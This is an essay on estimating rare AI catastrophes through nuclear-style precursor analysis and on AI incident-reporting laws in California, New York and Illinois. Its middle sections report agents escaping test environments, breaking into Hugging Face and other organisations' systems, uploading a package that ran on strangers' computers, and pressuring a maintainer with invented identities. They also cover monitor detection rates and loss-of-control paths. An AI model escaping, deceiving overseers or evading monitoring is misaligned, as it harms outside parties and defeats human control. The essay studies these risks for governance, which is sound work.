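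This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a new version may differ little from the last and some hazards persist across models. For example, a rule requiring developers to isolate their test environments would have been useful for every model of the past two years. But a rule might be obsolete before it took effect if it limited a particular capability or prescribed a test that newer models could recognise and evade.

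A slow rule can still be useful in aviation because airlines fly the same design for decades. The fuel-tank rule, for example, protected passengers on planes built before TWA 800 exploded. An AI developer may have replaced a model before the evidence about it even arrives. Australia's health insurance agency received OpenAI's email 83 days after the Medicare breach, longer than the recent gap between OpenAI's releases.

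## Nuclear accidents and the estimation of rare disasters

Rules take years to write, so a regulator that waited for an AI catastrophe before starting to write them would be far too late. A regulator that started earlier would have to judge the chance of a catastrophe from smaller incidents, or from the fact that none has happened yet. Nuclear power is a good test of whether anyone can do this, because its worst accidents are rare and hugely expensive, and engineers and statisticians have spent half a century trying to estimate how likely they are.

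### What a record without disasters can show

Suppose that every use of a system carries the same chance of disaster, p, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n uses without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

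**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n uses with no disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per use is roughly 3/n.

A developer whose agents complete 100,000 test runs without escaping can therefore be fairly confident that they escape in fewer than 3 runs per 100,000. But if it then runs them 100 million times a year, the test result is still compatible with almost 3,000 escapes a year. For short records the limit is nearly useless. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions were compatible with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight. (The rule gives 33%, because it overshoots a little when n is small.)

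The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported a disaster. That is a safe assumption for a nuclear meltdown, but not for an agent that hides its actions. If only 5% of escapes are detected and reported, the developer's upper limit on the escape rate rises from 3 to 60 per 100,000 runs.

Under international guidelines, new reactors should suffer core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. Showing this from a record with no core damage would take 300,000 reactor-years, or about 750 years for the world's 400 or so reactors. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence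 interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. This interval is probably too narrow, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

### When a few events dominate the total

The frequency of incidents says little about total harm when their sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, dominated by a few extreme events. The simplest model of such a tail is the Pareto distribution:

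**P(X > x) = (x_min ÷ x)^α**

X is the size of an incident, x_min is the smallest size the model covers, and α (alpha) determines how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1, incidents above $10 billion are a tenth as common as those above $1 billion.

| α | Chance of exceeding 10 × x_min | Chance of exceeding 1,000 × x_min | Average size |
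|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 × x_min |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 × x_min |
| 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 × x_min |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 130 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 32 | infinite |

Small errors in α change the estimated probability of extreme incidents far more than that of moderate ones. Suppose a regulator estimates from 50 incidents that α is 1. The standard error is about α ÷ √50, or 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.72 to 1.28. Over that interval, the chance that the next incident is more than 1,000 times the minimum could be as high as 1 in 150 or as low as 1 in 6,800.

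No accident can cost more than everything on Earth, so the average cost can't literally be infinite. In practice, an infinite average means that the average of the recorded incidents keeps jumping upwards as the record grows, because every so often one incident costs more than most of the earlier ones put together.

The average can mislead even when it is finite. If incidents cost at least $1 million and α is 1.1, the true average is $11 million, but half of that comes from incidents above $1 billion, which make up 1 in 2,000. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and incidents below $1 billion average about $5.5 million. Most regulators with such a record would underestimate the total harm by half or more, even if companies had reported every incident honestly.

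### Nuclear accidents and stolen data

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, fitted a Pareto tail to the costs of nuclear accidents. They searched published sources for events between 1946 and 2014 that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage, and found 174. They estimated the total cost of each, including cleanup, evacuation, lost output and $6 million per death. They fitted the tail only to accidents that cost more than $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

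The pattern changed around 1980, soon after Three Mile Island. Among accidents above the threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, and there were fewer accidents per operating reactor. But the tail grew much heavier, with an α of about 0.55 for the 59 later accidents. The industry had apparently become better at preventing moderate accidents but not the worst ones. It may also have started to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not changed.

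In the journal version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) put α between 0.5 and 0.6. With an α of 0.5, one in 71 accidents above the $20 million threshold would cost more than $100 billion, compared with one in 166 with an α of 0.6. Their models give an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, compared with 50 years in the 2015 draft. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined, so a record of only those 173 would have included about a sixth of the total cost.

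The researchers had to assume a maximum cost for a single accident to get a finite average. They estimated an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum was ten times higher. Data can't show which maximum is right until an accident comes close to it.

Data breaches have a similar distribution. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) measured breaches by the number of people whose personal details were lost and found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. A breach ten times as large was only about five times as rare. The exponent was the same across types and sizes of organisation. With an exponent this low, doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical total loss by about 2.7. A regulator who forecast ten years of losses by doubling a typical five-year total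 would underestimate the typical ten-year total by about a quarter, even if security stayed the same.

Later work found that this growth must stop somewhere. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) estimates an even heavier tail, but with a finite maximum. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that a Pareto distribution with a maximum and a lognormal distribution fit the largest hacks equally well. The two distributions can still give different estimates for hacks larger than any in the data, and those are the estimates a regulator most needs.

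### Two limits on extrapolation

A fitted tail predicts the largest events well only if they arise in much the same way as the smaller ones. Nuclear accidents may not meet this condition. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette ranked accidents by the radiation they released, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union formed a cluster well above the curve that fitted the rest. They call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point one failure sets off others until nobody can control the accident. The evidence is reasonable for radiation (p = 0.04) but weaker for cost (p ≈ 0.1), and it comes from very few accidents.

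If dragon-kings are real, a curve fitted to ordinary accidents will understate the worst case, and preventing ordinary accidents may not prevent a disaster, as at Texas City. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) finds, across six databases, that minor and serious events tend to be correlated, to varying degrees. AI could also produce dragon-kings. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how a small fluctuation could push an AI system past a threshold at which harm suddenly jumps. The model is theoretical and does not estimate where any real system's threshold lies.

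The second limit is that the process may change. After Three Mile Island, plants introduced full-scale control room simulators and new emergency instructions, so accidents from the 1970s are a poor guide to the 1990s. AI changes much faster than reactors do, and a record that combines incidents involving the chatbots of 2023 and the agents of 2026 may not represent either well. Discarding old incidents avoids this problem but leaves fewer to analyse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has similarly noted that improving safety has left too few nuclear incidents for meaningful statistics.

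Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette argue that the risk of nuclear accidents can be estimated, while some nuclear experts consider it unknowable because each reactor is different and the industry learns from every accident. Insurers, they point out, also cover companies that learn from their mistakes, and still find stable patterns in their losses. Their argument is stronger, because leaving extreme accidents out of a calculation in effect treats their probability as zero, which is a far worse estimate than "once in 60 to 150 years". But a statistical estimate of extreme accidents is useful mainly for decisions that would be the same anywhere in its range. It supports their proposal to make operators post bonds against the cost of accidents, since a disaster is a serious financial risk at either end of the range, but it can't show whether last year's safety measures worked.

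### Scoring the disasters that didn't happen

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, take an event that happened and calculate how likely it was to end in core damage, given everything that had already gone wrong. This method does not require a fitted curve. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that an expert committee recommended it in 1978 and that the agency started the programme in the summer of 1979.

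Suppose a storm cuts off the outside electricity that a nuclear plant needs to pump cooling water. The plant has two emergency generators, and tests suggest that both fail together once in 1,000 attempts. When they do, the staff fail to restore power in time once in ten. The conditional probability of core damage, given the storm, is therefore 1 in 10,000. If one generator is out for repair and the other fails once in 50 attempts, the probability rises to 1 in 500. If neither event damaged the core, a list of accidents would omit both, although the second was 20 times as likely to do so.

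Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect:

**expected core-damage accidents ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities of all observed precursors**

A hundred events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage add up to 0.1 expected accidents. If the events happened over 2,000 reactor-years, the estimated rate is one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, even though no core has melted.

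The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million probability of core damage. If the probability reaches one in 1,000, the event is a "significant precursor" and the agency reports it to Congress. A broken generator can qualify as a precursor, even without a storm or a shutdown, if it raised the chance of core damage enough during the weeks it was unavailable.

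Most event reports turn out to matter very little. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the agency received 165 event reports from plants in 2024, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. It learned of a tenth precursor, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, through an inspection, because the plant had filed no event report. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a regulator that tracked only the number of precursors would learn little about the risk.

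The method gave a rate of about one core-damage accident per 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that the rate then fell about a hundredfold as plants made changes after the Three Mile Island accident. That accident is the only meltdown at an American commercial reactor since 1969, and a single accident could not have revealed such a trend.

The method depends on a model of how accidents unfold, and the model can be incomplete. Between 2000 and 2010, the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the American precursors of any importance. Reports help by showing engineers which paths they have missed. But a disaster that follows a path nobody has yet seen, even in part, adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate may be too low for extreme events such as the Fukushima tsunami.

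### The warning from Davis-Besse

Three Mile Island had an almost exact precursor. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The instruments misleadingly indicated too much water in the system, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* recounts that Mike Derivan, one of the operators, then realised what was happening. The crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at low power, and its core was unharmed.

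Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, knew about the problem. On 1 November Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, circulated a memo suggesting that it warn its other customers. A colleague in the department that trained operators replied that the crew had done the right thing, since everything had turned out all right (Devanney, in *A Little Background*). In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran emergency cooling analysis, sent a stronger memo. He called the matter very serious and wanted operators to leave the pumps on until pressure and temperature showed that it was safe to stop them. The company did not send the instruction to its customers.

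Thirteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators again cut back the emergency pumps. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The right engineers had already understood the danger, so better detection would not have helped. The warning was lost between two departments of Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC had communication problems of its own. Some rules were already in place, and the NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) cited the company under one that required procedures for evaluating defects or telling customers about them.

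Whoever replied to Kelly judged the event by how it ended, which is the mistake that precursor analysis is meant to prevent. An analyst would have asked what would have happened if the reactor had been at full power, or if Derivan had taken two hours to work out the problem. Newspapers reported in 1979 that passing on the company's analyses might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. This is plausible because Dunn's instruction addressed the action that the crew there got wrong, although a confused crew might not have followed it.

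### Tail estimates for AI

Nobody seems to have published an α fitted to the harm from AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closest to describing the tail from actual losses. It suggests that incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest losses are growing, and warns that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control extreme risks. Nuclear accidents followed a similar pattern after 1980, but the paper's account of AI incidents is an interpretation of a few trends, not a measurement.

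*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes borrowing the distribution of losses from an older technology, such as conventional warehouse robots, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy tail. Experts choose that probability and the weight of the tail, so until data arrive the result mostly reflects their opinion.

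The choice of probability distribution can matter more than any number that goes into it. In its simplest case, *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses an exponential distribution for the size of catastrophic losses. The chance of a loss more than ten times the average is then 1 in 22,000, compared with about 1 in 180 under a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1.

The most rigorous AI estimates concern a model's outputs, because developers can generate as much of that data as they like. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) both estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then use the highest estimates to forecast the worst query after release. If one query in a million makes a model more likely than not to give out weapon instructions, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of including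 no such query, but ten million real queries will almost certainly include at least one. Extrapolating from the test can reveal this risk before release if the test queries resemble real ones, but people who deliberately try to misuse a model may write very different queries. The forecast also counts harmful answers without measuring the harm they cause.

### Which AI incidents could be precursors

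An incident can be a precursor to disaster even if nobody is hurt. In a loss of control, an AI system might first escape, then evade detection and obtain money or computers, and finally resist shutdown. A precursor would complete part of this path. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had completed the first step and part of the second. For mass harm through misuse, a precursor might be the theft of a model's weights, or a user getting past the safeguards and obtaining working instructions for a weapon.

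The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes two further sets of incidents from last summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. In one case the model registered with a public software library and uploaded a package, which ran on 15 strangers' computers. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

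All these incidents happened where some safety filters were off, no one was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. A nuclear analyst would treat these as degraded conditions, like a generator under repair, and count the added risk for as long as they lasted, even if no agent escaped. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise recommends regular audits to find weakened controls before an event exploits them. OpenAI may have had a precursor comparable to Davis-Besse. It disclosed that, before the Hugging Face attack, earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up.

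*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers a broad definition of an incident that would cover most of these cases. Before releasing a model, a developer would state its reasons for believing that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident. This definition does not require a list of harms, but a developer that gave vague reasons would have fewer incidents to report.

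So far, analysts have mostly counted or ranked AI precursors. The Institute for Security and Technology rated last summer's incidents as Level 2 on a scale that runs from normal operation at Level 0 to the collapse of human control at Level 5. The scale can alert officials to a worsening pattern, but it assigns no probabilities, so an analyst can't add up several Level 2 incidents to estimate risk. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the researchers call hundreds of mostly low-stakes incidents "precursor behaviors". A related observatory has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, mainly from posts on X by software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). If the NRC's experience is any guide, a handful of these incidents matter far more than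 all the rest, and a count doesn't show which ones.

To score AI incidents as the NRC scores nuclear ones, analysts would need a causal model with a probability for each remaining step. Suppose that each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing could have become a catastrophe only if nobody noticed for a week (1 in 5), the agents copied themselves to outside servers (1 in 20), nobody could shut the copies down (1 in 10), and the copies then did catastrophic damage (1 in 100). Each incident would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and all 80 together would add up to about 1 in 1,250. But these probabilities are invented, and if the last three could each be five times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 156,000.

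Nuclear engineers can estimate these probabilities because plants have started their generators and pumps thousands of times. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why this is harder for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but not the ways a general-purpose AI model might. Incident records seldom say which capabilities a system used. Most current risk models also treat the steps leading to an accident as independent, although an AI skilled enough to escape is probably better at hiding too. Experts haven't agreed on what kind of diagram to use, either.

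A few groups have started adapting nuclear risk methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reworks the nuclear approach so that assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to social harm and place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on the event trees and fault trees that nuclear engineers use. In work on cyberattacks that Jackson and colleagues review, experts convert a model's scores on hacking tests into the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds. These methods estimate risk from a model's abilities, and none appears to have produced a running total from actual incidents, as the NRC does.

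Developers could replace some of the guesses with measurements by planting simulated escapes among their ordinary test runs and counting how many their monitors catch, much as nuclear plants test their generators. If the monitors caught 450 out of 500, the estimated chance of missing an escape would be about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 13%. Real agents might hide better than simulated ones, so the true figure could be higher. The later steps are much harder to test safely, because testing whether anyone could shut down an agent's copies on outside servers would require letting the agent make those copies.

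## Proposals to make AI incident reports trigger regulation

Analysts can score a precursor only if they hear about it, and California's reporting law did not cover the clearest AI precursor so far, the July attack on Hugging Face. Companies, lawmakers and researchers have since proposed ways for officials to learn of more incidents, and to learn of them sooner. Fewer have proposed requiring officials to act on what they learn.

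### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose attacks by AI agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it did not support until after Governor Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

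OpenAI's definition would fix the most obvious defect in SB 53, because it requires neither an injury nor a finding about catastrophic risk. It would cover the Hugging Face attack and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The word "could" might also cover a failed break-in, such as the one researchers allege at RubyGems. But the definition would leave out the takeover of the German wiki, which anyone could edit, and any case in which a model deceived only its own developer. A company could lose control of its agents inside its own systems dozens of times without having a "serious incident" under this definition.

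The monitoring duty may matter more than the definition, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. But automated monitors won't catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Monitoring is also expensive, which has made some people suspicious of OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the new rules could create a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it wanted fewer state rules, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. The objection is fair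 for monitoring, but it is weak for reporting because a report under SB 53 is a few sentences long and only developers of the largest models have to file one. Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to developers with revenue above $500 million, as they did with SB 53's fines, but that would exempt small developers, which can also lose control of a model.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and no amending bill appears to have passed since. In October, lawmakers questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

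### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy California's definition of an incident but change the deadline and the recipient.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | SB 53's four descriptions | The same four | The same four |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
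| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
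| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First yearly report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

New York's legislative leaders won the shorter deadline in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Her version, like California's law, would have allowed 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)).

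New York's three-day deadline could bring in reports much sooner than California's fifteen-day one. Suppose a law had covered the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and that the alert of 27 June gave the company enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under New York's deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, nine days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Under California's, it could have waited until 12 July, three days after they entered. But a developer in New York must still have reason to believe that a deceptive model "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the shorter deadline doesn't make that harder for its lawyers to dispute.

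New York's main advantage is that its incident reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which studied 74 ransomware reports and then tightened its binding cybersecurity rule. The department now also has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority over frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An agency usually can't change a statutory definition, but it can often explain what vague terms mean. A regulation specifying which kinds of deception increase catastrophic risk would remove much of the uncertainty that all three laws share.

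The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes large developers pay for administering the law, so the office should have the money for staff to read the reports. The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies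 and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could discover that a developer was bad at detecting them. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, which the audit requirement doesn't mention. Legislators could add a few words to the audit requirement so that auditors also check the number of incidents reported.

### Reporting for learning or for enforcement

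A wider definition won't produce useful reports if companies are afraid to write them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares how other industries handle this, and finds that few systems try to serve both learning and enforcement, because each goal favours different choices:

| Choice | To learn from incidents | To hold companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
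| Duty to report | Often voluntary | Mandatory |
| Who reports | Employees, users and researchers as well as companies | Mainly companies, with complaints from the public |
| Recipient | A body that can't punish | A regulator |
| Identity | Confidential or anonymous | Company named |
| Events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Serious harm |
| Next step | Share the lessons | Audit or penalise |

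Suppose an engineer notices that agents have got past a filter without doing any damage. An analyst trying to learn from the event needs her to report it at once, guess at the cause and admit that her team skipped a check. A prosecutor could use that admission as evidence against her employer, so the company's lawyers will want her to wait and write less. If the law bars prosecutors from using the report, she can be frank, but the state may then be unable to punish a reckless company.

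Illinois has chosen to use incident reports for enforcement, since every report goes straight to the attorney general. New York's office must consider passing its reports to the state's attorney general. Developers have seen California's attorney general cite OpenAI's own disclosures in a lawsuit, so they are unlikely to voluntarily report near misses to Illinois or New York.

Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal. A state could require named reports of serious events, while a separate body, with no power to punish, collected reports of near misses. Aviation has both kinds of system, but Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines do. When American rail regulators copied aviation's confidential system, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. AI developers compete fiercely, and they have almost no unions, whereas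 aviation's unions help to run some of its voluntary programmes.

The closest thing AI has to a voluntary system is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it, but how they use it in practice is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025).

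Members of the public in all three states can also report incidents, but most will probably complain elsewhere. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. If a reporting law left out the complaints AI companies receive from users, regulators would miss most of what users know.

Security officials also worry that reports could leak. An account of how agents escaped may show an attacker a flaw that other companies haven't repaired. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and New York also requires its office to restrict which staff can see companies' assessments of internal risks. The short statements these laws require contain little that an attacker could use. Fuller reports would be more useful for rulemaking but more dangerous if stolen, which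 is a good reason to keep technical details with one well-protected agency instead of sending copies to several.

### Sorting and counting

Critics of a lower threshold fear that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At that ratio, a regulator that expected ten harmful AI incidents a year would have to prepare for 3,000 near misses. That number alone isn't prohibitive, since it is about a third of the crash reports that NHTSA expects each year, but AI incidents can take much longer to handle. A crash report takes two hours, while the first independent analysis of the Hugging Face attack took three experts weeks.

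Officials therefore need triage, a quick way to decide which reports deserve a full investigation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One member of their writing group, Michael Chen, now works at the state office that receives the reports. The nuclear regulator screens out most event reports and still finds precursors among the rest, which suggests that strict triage can still be careful.

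AI regulators will find this harder because they lack a shared scale of severity. Sidhu and colleagues list other gaps that would weaken any count. Nobody has settled what separates a near miss from an incident, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Around 700 agents joined the message board before the Hugging Face attack, and one official might record that as a single event while another records hundreds. Dates are also uncertain, because an incident's end date on the European Commission's template could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

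Better categories could solve some of this, but they go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". If officials keep revising the categories, they can no longer compare one year with the next.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Suppose that officials received good reports and counted them properly. They could still do nothing, unless an evidence trigger obliged them to act.

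Companies already use triggers of a kind. New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe the safeguards it applies as a result. In August, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security. This is how a trigger should work, because the finding led to a restriction before anyone outside the company was hurt. The main objection is that the company chose the threshold, ran the test and decided when to resume. Under both laws, it could also change the threshold if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

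A government could instead set the threshold in advance. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by experts in China and Britain, recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, against preset thresholds, and keep the ability to shut the system down. It recommends quick response and containment for frequent harms that spread fast, and monitoring and early adjustment for slow ones. This division makes sense because incident reports can guide policy on frequent harms but would come too late for an irreversible one. However, the report acknowledges that experts still poorly understand what conditions would set off a catastrophe. An official choosing a threshold today might choose badly, as Congress did after the Colgan crash, when it set a flight-hours requirement that both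 pilots had already met.

The sponsor of the Illinois law, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). Her law relies mainly on audits of companies' own commitments, so the state doesn't have to pick a threshold, but a company with weak commitments could pass an audit.

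None of the three state laws triggers regulation after a set number of incident reports. Such a trigger would be simple to write but easy to defeat. If ten reports of escaped agents automatically led to a rule on test environments, and 5% of escapes reached the regulator, it would take about 200 escapes to trigger the rule. If half reached the regulator, it would take 20. Developers would also have a strong reason to decide that the next event didn't qualify, because they would know that the tenth report would bring the rule. A legislature could reduce this problem by using a number that companies don't control, such as the rate of escapes that independent reviewers find in a random sample of logs.

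### Emergency orders, investigators and review dates

An emergency power would let officials act on a single report. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a pause mechanism. He expects the best chance of passing it to come in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office. A binding pause would address a Google DeepMind employee's complaint, quoted by The Next Web, that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down and that some competitors would never do so voluntarily.

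The main objection to a pause comes from Lehane's own account of the threat. He says that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind, and that Americans will need superior models to defend themselves. A pause would hold back those defenders without slowing the open models. The objection is strongest against a broad power, because a short pause on one developer's unsafe tests would delay defenders much less than a halt to all training. But any power to pause work would also discourage reporting, since a company that expects a report to stop its work for two months has more reason to interpret the law narrowly than one that expects only a phone call.

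New York and Illinois have taken a small step towards the power to stop a frontier model from operating. From January, no large developer may operate one in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts but nothing about safety, so it is closer to a business registration than to the approvals that let the FAA ground an aircraft.

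An investigation board would address a different weakness, the lack of reliable evidence about causes. Wei and Heim offer the National Transportation Safety Board as a model. It is insulated from politics and lets companies and outside experts take part in its inquiries, which gives them a reason to cooperate. An AI board with the same access could have examined why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a question outside the remit of the investigators OpenAI invited. Such a board can only make recommendations, and the NTSB's long campaign for cockpit traffic displays shows how little these can achieve. Still, the NTSB's findings gave Congress a detailed case for the equipment, which a collection of short incident reports could not have done.

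Review dates are the mildest way to force a decision, and the only one of these ideas that states have already enacted for incident reports. Each year, New York's office must publish a report with any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act, and Illinois's agency must do the same for its law. Both can include other information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. This could be useful because an office that received no reports could still describe incidents that fell outside the law's definition.

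But neither legislature has to respond, and the reports are due late. Illinois's first is due two years after its law takes effect. If OpenAI kept up its recent pace of one new frontier model every two months, it would release about 12 in that time.

### Federal plans

Congress could replace all of these arrangements. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn the three states' approach into federal law (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

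Opponents of state regulation have wanted a single national policy for some time. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few large states are imposing costly rules on the whole country and will hold back innovation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objected to an early version of the act, arguing that the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to materials, not from AI. That argument is reasonable for weapons but doesn't extend to cyberattacks, because an AI agent needs no special materials to break into a server.

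The cost argument is stronger for audits than for incident reports. A developer can send nearly the same short statement to all three states because their definitions match. All three laws also allow the state to accept an equivalent federal report instead of a state one. Illinois would do so only if the federal rules also required independent audits that covered incident reporting, though it is unclear whether Illinois's own audits cover it.

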